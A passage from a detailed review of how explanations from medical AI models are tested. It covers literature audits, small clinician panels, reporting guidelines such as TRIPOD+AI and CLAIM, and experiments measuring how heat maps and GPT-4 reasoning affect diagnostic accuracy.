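If none of the unread papers had run a study, the share of papers with one would be 0.7 per cent. If 5 per cent of them had, there would be about 900 more such papers, and the share would be 5.6 per cent. Suh and colleagues allowed for error and argued that even a ten-fold increase would raise the share only to 7 per cent.

The error could be larger than that. Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Suh and colleagues report that one in five of those papers evaluated explanations with users and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. If r were 20 per cent, the share for the whole field would be 20.4 per cent, or 29 times the headline figure. Papers at leading conferences may test their explanations more often than most, so 20.4 per cent is not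 an estimate for the field, but the true share could be above 7 per cent.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases in May 2024 for experiments in which people assessed explanations from a real AI model. The reviewers screened 8,226 titles and abstracts and, after full reading, accepted 82 healthcare papers. If the 128 papers counted by Suh and colleagues were the complete total for all fields, healthcare would account for nearly two thirds of it. But the reviewers had also set aside 967 papers that passed the first screening and were not about healthcare. If those had survived full reading at the same rate as the healthcare papers (82 of 274), they would add about 290, bringing the total to around 370. That is almost three times the count by Suh and colleagues, though still only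 2 per cent of 18,254.

The 0.7 per cent figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The denominator also includes papers that may not need a user study. Suh and colleagues mention papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where experts can check the discovered principle directly, but believe these are a small minority.

### Three audits of medical papers

Fotopoulos covered a narrower field, AI in cancer imaging. Searches of PubMed and Scopus for work published from 2017 to 2024 returned 2,715 records on AI and cancer, which reviewers narrowed to 371 imaging studies. Three reviewers divided these studies and read them in full, and a fourth checked random samples of ten. They found that 193 studies, or 52 per cent, included some validation of their explanations.

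The selection rule raised this share, because the reviewers excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially, and these were presumably the least likely to have tested their explanations. The reviewers rejected 194 papers at the full-text stage. If they had kept all 194 and none had tested its explanations, the share would have been 34 per cent. This adjustment is rough, because some of the 194 were about other kinds of data and the reviewers had already dropped many more papers at the abstract stage.

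The definition of validation was also broad. It included interviews and surveys in which doctors said whether the explanations were logical, even if the study had not presented this as validation. Of the 193 studies, 104 relied mainly on experts or users, 74 combined methods, 8 checked the explanations against clinical or biological knowledge, and only 10 relied on quantitative metrics. The figure of 10 understates the use of metrics, because the 74 mixed studies usually paired expert feedback with another kind of check. But many of the metrics scored predictions rather than explanations, and the experts typically judged plausibility.

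Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) used a stricter definition in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* and found a much lower figure. They searched three databases for papers from January 2012 to July 2021 that presented and evaluated a transparent technique for analysing medical images. They kept 68 papers from 2,508 records, and two of the researchers coded each paper independently. Only 3 of the 68, or 4 per cent, had evaluated the system with its intended users.

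In one of the three studies, eight radiologists tried to predict the model's diagnosis from its explanations. In another, 14 pathologists rated a decision aid for qualities such as objectivity and reliability. In the third, a dermatologist helped an algorithm group images, but the study measured only the quality of the grouping and did not test anyone's understanding.

The 4 per cent figure for these 68 papers would be much higher under broader definitions of testing. In four more papers, researchers asked one or two experts for their opinion of the explanations or the output, which Chen and colleagues did not count as a user study. Including them would raise the share to 10 per cent. Another 37 per cent figure comes from the 25 papers that discussed whether the highlighted regions or features agreed with clinical knowledge. An auditor who accepted such discussion as validation would report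 that figure instead of 4 per cent.

*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in heart research. It included every paper that applied an explanation method to cardiac data, which was 213 of the 501 found in four databases searched up to August 2023. According to the preprint of the review, 43 per cent of the 213 did not assess their explanations, and 37 per cent compared them with earlier publications. Experts assessed the explanations in 23 papers, and 27 papers used a metric or statistical method. Three did both, so 47 papers (22 per cent) used at least one of these two approaches.

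| Audit | Papers in the denominator | What counted as a test | Share with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainability, all fields | Human study, if the abstract used certain phrases | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 of these whose abstracts used the phrases | Human study | 54% |
| Chen and colleagues | 68 on medical imaging | Evaluation with intended users | 4% |
| Salih and colleagues | 213 on cardiology | Experts or metrics | 22% |
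| Salih and colleagues | The same 213 | Experts, metrics or comparison with earlier papers | 57% |
| Fotopoulos | 371 on cancer imaging | Any reported validation | 52% |

Even under the generous rules, 43 per cent of the cardiology papers and 48 per cent of the cancer imaging papers had no test. These results are more reliable than the 0.7 per cent figure because reviewers read the papers. They apply to medicine, and there is no reason to assume the same rates in driving or legal research.

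### Tests that explanations almost never fail

Comparing an explanation with earlier publications is a weak test because, as Salih and colleagues warn, researchers may pick findings that match their explanations and ignore the rest. Among the 23 papers in their review with expert assessment, the explanations agreed fully with the experts' expectations in 11 and partly in 12. Only one paper in the whole review reported explanations that contradicted earlier findings.

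That record is surprisingly good, given how often heat maps missed the radiologists' outlines in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues. Cardiac data may be easier, but it seems more likely that researchers chose lenient comparisons or did not publish failures.

Agreement with medical knowledge does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. The false reason printed for the Ward 4 patient would easily have passed a literature check. Some reviewers draw the wrong conclusion from such agreement. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, which covers 28 studies, treats the match between explanations and known heart disease as encouraging evidence that adds confidence in the AI.

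Some of the cardiology papers tested the model by removing the inputs that the explanation ranked highest, or shuffling their values, and checking whether accuracy fell. But the same category includes a paper that compared heat maps with the outline of the target region by eye. The count of 27 papers with a metric or statistical method is therefore an upper limit on how many used one to test faithfulness.

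The gap is wider in studies with users. Of the 82 studies Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 29 measured trust, two measured reliance (willingness to hand control to the system), and only one measured whether the causes given in the explanation matched the model's reasoning. Nearly all the studies that measured trust therefore did not also check whether the explanation was true. Some teams may have tested faithfulness in a separate paper, and a user study is not the natural place for it.

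### Who took part

Studies that test explanations on people can be small or poorly reported. Of the 23 cardiology papers with expert assessment that Salih and colleagues reviewed, four relied on a single expert, and the reviewers could not list the number of experts for another 11. The largest panel had 13 medical experts with an average of 16 years' experience. Among the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, who may have recruited people inclined to give favourable ratings.

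Reviews that looked only at evaluations with people found slightly larger panels. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 31 studies of clinical decision support from highly ranked journals and conferences. The number of participants ranged from 3 to 116, with a median of about 16, and only nine studies had 30 or more. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 5,295 records for 2018 to 2023 to 42 papers in which medical professionals had evaluated explanations. Most of these papers had no more than ten participants.

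If 12 of 16 doctors in a study say an explanation is helpful, the approval rate is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 93 per cent. Even if the 16 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with only about half of all doctors finding the explanation helpful. A panel of that size can be enough for interviews meant to discover what confuses people, but it is too small to estimate how many people an explanation helps unless the effect is very large.

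Papers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Only 10 of those gave confidence scores for their results, and six acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. In the survey by Babakov and colleagues, 29 of 42 papers reported no test of statistical significance.

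Many of the studies Suh and colleagues found used college students in place of specialists, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 18 healthcare papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge, for example when people without medical training evaluated a breast cancer prediction. Testing a chart on students can show whether it is readable but not whether an oncologist would notice that the model had relied on the wrong feature.

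### What participants had to do

Some evaluation questions almost guaranteed a favourable answer. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that asked participants which of two explanations was more explainable, when one came from the method being tested and the other contained grammatical errors or flawed logic.

Babakov and colleagues surveyed 42 papers. In 24 of them, medical professionals gave opinions about the system without making a decision about a patient. The questions could also mix opinions of the explanation with opinions of the prediction. Respondents to one questionnaire had to say whether "the predicted result is reasonable" and then whether "the explanation of the prediction is clear and reasonable". A doctor who agrees with the diagnosis can say yes to the first question without looking at the explanation.

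The choice of comparison matters even more. Sixteen of the papers assessed the explanation method without comparing it to anything. Another 14 compared professionals working unaided with professionals using the explained AI. If the second group does better, the improvement may come entirely from the AI's prediction. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to give one group the prediction alone and another group the prediction with its explanation. The survey's breakdown of results lists only two papers that made this comparison, one with a positive result and one with a mixed result.

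None of the 42 teams had preregistered their study (publicly recorded the planned measurements and analysis before collecting data). Without such a record, readers cannot tell whether a team measured several things and reported only the ones that came out well. The teams reported a positive effect in 21 papers, a mixed effect in 14 and an effect that was not positive in one. The rest were unclear. Positive results were somewhat more common among papers without a significance test (15 of 28) than among those with one (6 of 13), but these numbers are too small to show that the missing tests explain the difference.

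Gambetti and colleagues also reported favourable results, with clinicians' views positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. They recorded attitudes, which can differ from performance. Their positive group includes a skin cancer study with 116 clinicians in which explanations raised confidence and trust but did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. Their neutral group includes a neurology study in which clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse, a harm that a count of negative attitudes would miss.

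### Whether testing is becoming more common

The number of evaluations with people is growing. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues accepted, 80 appeared in 2019 or later, even though their search had no start date. Most of the 31 studies in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar also found more multidisciplinary research on explanations in healthcare since 2023, often with technical metrics and user assessments in the same study (*Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data*, 2025).

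The number of papers offering explanations has grown too, so a rising count of tests does not mean that a larger share of papers test their explanations. More than half of the cancer imaging studies reviewed by Fotopoulos, 200 of 371, came out in 2024 alone. The review shows that code sharing rose from 15.8 per cent of studies in 2017–2023 to 19 per cent in 2024, but it gives no such figures for validation. It also notes that recent authors more often say what an explanation is for, such as letting a doctor verify the location of a lesion, which at least makes the claim testable.

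Comparing audits from different years does not show whether testing has become more common. Suh and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, in which none of 23 workshop papers had tested explanations on people, and a later survey, in which eight of 25 papers on reinforcement learning had. The surveys covered different kinds of paper, which may explain the increase. A more direct comparison is between papers that cited Miller and colleagues, who had criticised the field for neglecting people, and papers that did not. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited them, and six of those included a human evaluation, which is discouragingly close to the proportion among the rest.

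### Missing tests and overclaims

A paper that claims only to have computed SHAP values has not overclaimed, even if it never tests its explanations, but the audits would still count it among the papers with no validation. A paper with a much bolder claim would count as validated under the rules Fotopoulos used if its authors had asked two colleagues for their opinion. To measure overclaiming, an auditor would have to record the wording of each claim and grade the evidence against it, and none of the audits described here did so systematically.

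Chen and colleagues recorded how each system was evaluated and who it was for. Only 30 of the 68 papers named the intended users, and 21 did not even imply who they were, so readers could not know to whom the system was supposed to be transparent. Forty-nine papers reported no measurement beyond performance on the main task. The reviewers concluded that many papers claimed transparency without defining users or reporting rigorous validation, and they advised against making such claims without a user evaluation.

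Two other counts show that an abstract is poor evidence that anyone tested the explanations on people. Among the 237 on-topic papers that Suh and colleagues selected for phrases such as "user evaluation", 109 (46 per cent) had no human study. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found no user study in 84 (31 per cent) of the 274 healthcare papers that had passed their first screening. These percentages give only a weak indication of how often abstracts overclaim, because some of the abstracts may only have mentioned plans for a user study, and the second team deliberately kept doubtful cases for full reading.

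## What reporting guidelines and peer reviewers ask about explanations

Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what the report of a particular kind of study must state. Since 2020, several groups have written guidelines for medical AI. A checklist item on how authors tested their explanations would require them to describe a test or admit that they had not done one. Of the main guidelines for prediction models, trials, diagnostic tests and medical images, only the one for images has such an item.

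### How a guideline is made

TRIPOD is a reporting guideline for prediction models, first published in 2015 and written mainly for conventional statistical models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a version that also covers machine learning. The organisers started with 65 candidate items from earlier checklists and from reviews of what prediction papers leave out. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item anonymously, see how the whole group rated it, and rate a revised list. The first round had 170 participants and the second had 200. Items that at least 70 per cent rated as desirable or essential went forward, and the organisers dropped, merged or reworded the rest. In July 2022, 28 people met online to discuss 17 of the remaining 59 items, with one minute to vote on each. The final checklist has 27 items, some of them divided,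 for a total of 52 subitems.

The voting threshold can decide which items a reporting guideline includes. For CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reports of randomised trials, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, required each item to get 80 per cent support at a meeting of 31 people. An item on poor-quality input data got 77 per cent, one vote short if everyone voted. The group reworded it, and it passed a second vote with 97 per cent. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the first small studies of an AI system with real patients, had the same threshold but only 16 voters, so four votes against an item could keep it out. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, acknowledge that this procedure favours conservatism,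 since only widely accepted ideas get enough votes.

A reporting guideline covers what authors report, not how well they did the work. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to PROBAST+AI for judging the risk of bias. According to Vasey and colleagues, authors who did not do an analysis can satisfy the item about it by saying so and giving a reason. An item on explanation validation would therefore not force authors to test their explanations, but it would still be useful because readers could see at once when no test had been done.

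### What the checklists ask

None of the 52 subitems in TRIPOD+AI mentions explanation methods. Under item 12e, authors should report the measures and plots they used to evaluate the model's performance. Under item 22, they should provide the full model, for example as a formula, as code or through an online interface, so that others can make predictions for new patients. An outsider with access to the model could also test an explanation, as the technician did in the Ward 4 example. Collins and colleagues note that it is unclear even which predictors some machine learning models use, but they do not say why the checklist has no item on explanations.

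The T in TRIPOD stands for "transparent", which describes the reporting. A paper can comply with every item of TRIPOD+AI even if nobody can interpret its model, so compliance does not support a claim that the model is transparent.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Under item 5(v), authors should specify the system's output, including any heat maps, which the glossary counts as output. Under item 5(vi), they should explain how the output contributed to decisions, including what expertise and training people needed to understand it. From a good answer, readers would learn whether clinicians used the explanations. Under item 19, authors should report the results of any analysis of performance errors or justify not doing one. The investigators decide what counts as an error, so they could include heat maps that highlighted the wrong lung, but they don't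 have to.

In the CONSORT-AI glossary, Liu and colleagues also assume that heat maps are faithful, defining them as visualizations of "the pixels that had the greatest influence on predicted class". Adebayo and colleagues' results for Guided Backpropagation suggest that some maps may not show this. Liu and colleagues also write that the maps display the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, which is true of plain gradient maps but not of Grad-CAM. An author who copied this definition into a paper without testing the maps would be overclaiming.

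CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for AI in medical imaging, does cover validation. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in the update *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, tell authors who used explainability methods to describe them, give their parameters and say how they validated them "in the current study" (item 31), so authors cannot simply cite someone else's test of Grad-CAM on different images.

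However, the summary table that authors fill in shortens item 31 to "Methods for explainability or interpretability". An author using only the table could enter the page number where the paper mentions Grad-CAM and consider the item done. The full text also does not specify what counts as validation. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" elsewhere because it is ambiguous, and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" for models, but they suggest no clearer term for explanations. A deletion test would satisfy item 31, and apparently so would a statement that two radiologists found the maps reasonable.

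*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes a process with over 240 participants that produced 18 new or modified items. None of the guideline's 40 numbered items concerns explanations. The items cover who will use the test and what expertise they need (15d), any analysis of errors, bias and fairness (23), and whether outputs are stored and open to audit (40b). An investigator could use stored outputs to check what the system showed a doctor, but not why it produced that output.

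The STARD-AI form has a column for the page on which each item appears. In *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a completed copy from a study that used acoustic features, that column is blank for items 23 and 40b. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions for authors.

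| Guideline | Kind of study | Closest items | Does it ask how authors tested explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or evaluating a prediction model | Performance measures (12e), access to the model (22) | No |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | Output (5v), its use in decisions (5vi), errors (19) | No |
| CLAIM (2024) | AI in medical imaging | Explainability methods (31) | Yes, if the authors used such methods |
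| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small studies with real patients | Intended users (2b) | No |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Intended users (15d), errors and bias (23), audit of outputs (40b) | No |

TRIPOD+AI is mainly for models that do not generate text. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for healthcare, including models that write rationales. It is a "living guideline" that emphasizes transparency, human oversight and reporting of task-specific performance, but neither oversight nor performance shows that a rationale is faithful.

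All six guidelines are for health research, so a paper on predicting court judgments or steering a car falls outside their scope.

### Why DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability

Vasey and colleagues report that the DECIDE-AI group considered an item on interpretability but left it out. Supporters said that interpretable outputs could increase trust, help clinicians combine the output with what else they know about the patient, and might matter to regulators. Some experts replied that an output can be clinically valuable even if no one can interpret it, and that the practical relevance of evaluating interpretability was still debatable. The group also noted that interpretability had no generally accepted measure. It left out an item on users' trust because trust had no accepted measure either.

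The point about clinical value is reasonable for systems that work without explanations, and it resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about aircraft collision avoidance. But if clinicians see an explanation, it may change what they do, so a report on the system's first use with patients should say whether anyone had checked the explanation.

The lack of an accepted measure is a weaker reason for omitting a reporting item, because a guideline can ask authors which measure they used, as CLAIM does, instead of choosing one. DECIDE-AI already lets authors answer that they did not do an analysis. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, asks authors to describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care. A question about what explanation those users saw, and how the authors had tested it, would have fit with these items.

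Vasey and colleagues attribute the omission to a need for more research and expect later versions to include new methods. Other researchers have since written a separate 14-item checklist for evaluating explanations, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*.

### A requirement that TRIPOD+AI does not contain

Authors can also overstate what a guideline requires. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, write that items 12e and 14 of TRIPOD+AI "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation". Item 12e is about performance measures such as discrimination (how well the model separates patients with and without the outcome) and calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones). Item 14 is about fairness, but authors only have to describe any approaches they used to address it.

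Zhang and colleagues also cite item 25 as support for interpreting a model's features with SHAP or LIME. That item calls for "an overall interpretation of the main results", meaning a discussion of what the study found, which a paper needs even if nobody can interpret its model.

Elsewhere in the same article, they describe item 12e correctly and say that TRIPOD+AI focuses on complete reporting rather than interpretability, so the mistake is probably carelessness. But they also say that an earlier study, which used SHAP to explain predictions of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, aligns with item 12e on "performance + interpretability". A reader who trusted this would think the SHAP analysis had met an official standard for explanations, when TRIPOD+AI has no such standard.

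The article's own proposals are more useful. It recommends repeating SHAP on 1,000 bootstrap samples (data sets drawn at random, with repeats, from the original) or with different random seeds, and failing models whose top factors change rank substantially. It also recommends checking that influential factors are medically plausible. The first test can detect an unstable explanation, but a stable one may still be unfaithful. A false explanation can also pass the second test, as it can the literature checks in the cardiology papers.

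### An "interpretable" study and the checklist

Zhang (2026), *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, reports a great deal without testing its explanations. In the study, 421 people aged 60 or over in Nanjing, China, wore motion sensors for a week and took the MoCA, a short test of memory and thinking. Zhang trained several models to predict who would score below 26, using age, body measurements, physical activity and features of the neighbourhood such as access to public transport. The title calls it "an interpretable machine-learning study".

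The main model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. On 126 people held back from training, it had an area under the curve of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight for each input. Nobody can read a large forest directly, so "interpretable" here refers to a post hoc explanation by TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models.

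Zhang says that the reporting adhered to TRIPOD+AI. The reference list includes only two papers from 2015 on the old TRIPOD, which the new version replaced. On several items the paper nevertheless does well:

- It states the intended purpose, which is to decide who should have a full cognitive assessment first, and says that the model cannot replace a diagnosis (item 3b).
- It reports discrimination, calibration and an estimate of clinical usefulness at different risk thresholds (item 12e).
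- It reports performance by sex, age and education, and describes attempts to reduce differences in error rates (item 14).

Other items are less complete. The title names the outcome but omits the target population, which item 1 requires. The section on model development lists XGBoost and LightGBM, which do not appear in the main results, and omits two algorithms that are in the results. Item 12c requires the type of model and all the steps in building it, so a careful reviewer should have asked about the discrepancy.

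The paper also contains mistakes that a reporting checklist is not designed to catch. The forest's calibration slope was 2.08, where 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close to the middle, but Zhang takes it to mean that they are too extreme. Item 12e only requires the author to state which measures were used, and the paper does. Zhang also describes discrimination as broadly similar across groups, although the area under the curve was 0.73 for people with at most primary education and 0.96 or more for those who had finished junior high or high school. The first group had only 25 people, so the difference is uncertain, but the data do not show that discrimination was similar.

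TRIPOD+AI has no item for explanations, so the paper goes beyond the guideline in reporting them. Zhang ranked the ten most important inputs by their average SHAP value on the held-back group and gave each a 95 per cent confidence interval from 500 bootstrap samples. Physical activity, sitting time, age, abdominal fat and access to transport came out as influential. The intervals are useful because they help readers avoid relying on small differences in rank. They seem to show how much the averages would vary with a different sample of people, but not how much they would vary if Zhang trained the forest again.

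The paper reports no faithfulness test, such as changing the top-ranked inputs and running the model again. The methods section also does not state whether the SHAP values were interventional or conditional. The choice matters when inputs are related, as the lactate example showed, and the study removed only pairs of inputs with a correlation of 0.80 or more. Activity and sitting time, for instance, may well be related below that level.

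Access to transport is the most doubtful of the influential inputs. The participants came from 15 communities, and Zhang measured each neighbourhood from the community's centre, so residents of the same community would have the same neighbourhood values. A forest could use these values to identify the community, much as the readmission model used the ward number. If one community had many people with low scores, the forest could learn this from some residents and apply it to others in the held-back group. TreeSHAP would correctly show that the forest used access to transport, perhaps with narrow bootstrap intervals, but a health worker would be wrong to conclude from this that poor transport is a sign of cognitive impairment.

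Zhang acknowledges part of this problem and recommends that future studies hold out whole communities from training, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on recognising them. Zhang does not apply the same caution to the explanations.

The study also did not test the explanations on users. Zhang argues that interpretability is critical for people in the community to trust the model and act on its outputs, and later says that interpretability "as assessed by SHAP" supports transparency when communities use it. SHAP produces explanations but does not measure whether anyone understands them. This is an overclaim by the definition used here, and the paper could satisfy all 52 subitems of TRIPOD+AI without correcting it.

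### What adherence scores measure

A 2024 review of 65 randomised trials of AI systems found that the median report satisfied 90 per cent of the applicable items in the CONSORT-AI guideline, although investigators said they had used the guideline for only 10 of the trials. A competent trial report would probably include many of these items anyway, such as the system's intended use.

Studies of prediction models did much worse. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies that predicted how COVID-19 patients would fare and found average adherence of 34 per cent. The 31 studies with conventional statistical models averaged 38 per cent on the old TRIPOD checklist, and the 22 machine learning studies averaged 28 per cent on TRIPOD+AI. All the studies appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so the machine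 learning authors could not have followed it. The two checklists also differ in content, and Partheniadis and colleagues advise caution in comparing the totals.

A study got credit for an item only if it reported every applicable element, so a study without credit may still have reported part of the item. None of the 22 machine learning studies got credit for item 12e, yet across both groups, 67 of the 71 models had a published figure for how well they separated patients in an outside data set. The result for item 22 is more worrying for anyone who wants to test an explanation independently, because only one of the 22 studies provided the full model, as the item requires.

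More recent work has similar gaps. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (Solano-Sandi, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of models that detect or predict age-related muscle loss. None fully followed TRIPOD+AI, and authors often did not share code or report performance in subgroups.

Readers can learn little about a paper's explanations from a high adherence score, even under CLAIM, the one checklist that covers their validation. If all 44 items apply and a paper satisfies every one except item 31, the item on explanations, its adherence is 43/44, or 98 per cent, and the score alone does not show which item is missing. Tejani and colleagues point out that they did not design CLAIM as a scoring system, though some researchers use it as one.

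Adherence rates for conditional items can also mislead. Partheniadis and colleagues report 100 per cent adherence to the TRIPOD+AI item on class imbalance, which concerns methods for handling outcomes that are much rarer or more common than the alternative, but the item applied to only one of the 22 studies. CLAIM's item 31 is also conditional, since it applies only to papers that used explainability methods. A review that reported 100 per cent adherence to it would need to state how many papers it applied to and what each had accepted as validation.

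Authors may have tested their explanations thoroughly and still lose marks for an incomplete abstract or a missing sample size calculation, so a low score is not evidence against an explanation.

### Editors and peer reviewers

Guidelines depend on journals to enforce them. Collins and colleagues want editors to require a completed checklist and peer reviewers to use it to find missing details. In the COVID-19 review, only 4 of the 53 studies appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to authors. Sixteen studies reported following it, but only seven supplied the checklist. Partheniadis and colleagues also cite a survey in which just 20 per cent of leading medical journals mentioned TRIPOD in their instructions to authors.

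Journal editors who helped develop CONSORT-AI said that submitted trial reports often lacked basic details about the AI system, such as its version, its inputs and outputs, and how users were supposed to act on its recommendations. Reviewers need these details to judge an explanation. If a report omits what appeared on the screen, for example, they cannot tell whether clinicians saw a heat map, a list of factors or only a score.

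Readers rarely learn what peer reviewers asked for, but the muscle-loss review gives one example. Solano-Sandi and colleagues report that they added an assessment of study quality in response to peer review, evidently because the reviewers wanted more than a count of reported items. The team used a general tool for observational studies, and they acknowledge that it does not cover problems specific to prediction models, such as overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that do not hold for new patients).

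The two 2026 papers with the overclaims also show what reviewers can miss. One misstated what TRIPOD+AI requires, which a reviewer could have caught by reading item 12e. The other stated that SHAP had assessed interpretability. TRIPOD+AI would not have helped a reviewer catch that, but the reviewer could have used the question in CLAIM's item 31 and asked how Zhang had validated the explanations.

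## How explanations affect clinicians and what medical regulators accept

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians may measure how much the clinicians trust the model, how often they agree with it, or how accurately they diagnose. Since trust can be misplaced, the most informative experiments include cases where the model is wrong.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such cases in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to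 be the cause.

The participants diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73 per cent. For six other patients, they also saw a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a systematically biased one for the other three. The biased model might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps.

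| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect, lowered accuracy slightly, or reversed more than half of the loss. The experiment gives no good evidence that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model, but it is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

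The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The heat map highlighted features related to age, such as bone density, that were clearly outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. An explanation can therefore show a model's fault and still fail if the reader does not recognise the fault or act on it.

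The 4.4-point gain for the standard model is the combined effect of predictions and heat maps, compared with clinicians who had no AI. Predictions alone produced a gain of 2.9 points, so the heat maps added about 1.5, and the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap heavily.

### Written reasons from a language model

A more recent experiment had a better result for explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 people), a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications (30), or a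 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23).

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points (95% interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
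| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges in the last two columns cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.)

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Part of this difference may come from the model's answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed those answers, and it got one more case right out of 20. A doctor who copied every answer without reading the explanation would have gained five points from that change.

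Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. They also looked only at cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats. In those cases, the reasoning group scored 94 per cent and the single-diagnosis group about 90 per cent, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this restriction also removes cases in which AI support made a larger difference. The study is encouraging, but how much the explanation itself helped remains uncertain.

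The paper concludes that the reasoning helped doctors to "identify and correct potential errors". Its figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning accepted its diagnosis 30 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The clearer benefit of seeing the reasoning was that radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more often, even when the explanation contained mistakes.

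The list of five did badly on errors, although doctors are trained to compare possible diagnoses in much the same way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can make readers forget possibilities that are not on it. Participants rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so their ratings did not show which one led to more accurate diagnoses.

This experiment may have had a better result than the one with heat maps for several reasons. The radiologists were specialists, and GPT-4 made ordinary mistakes instead of having a deliberate bias. Written reasoning also contains medical arguments that a doctor can check against the case, while a heat map only shows a location. Such arguments can be useful even if they are not faithful to the model. The experiment did not test faithfulness, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found such explanations unfaithful.

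### Why agreement can look like accuracy

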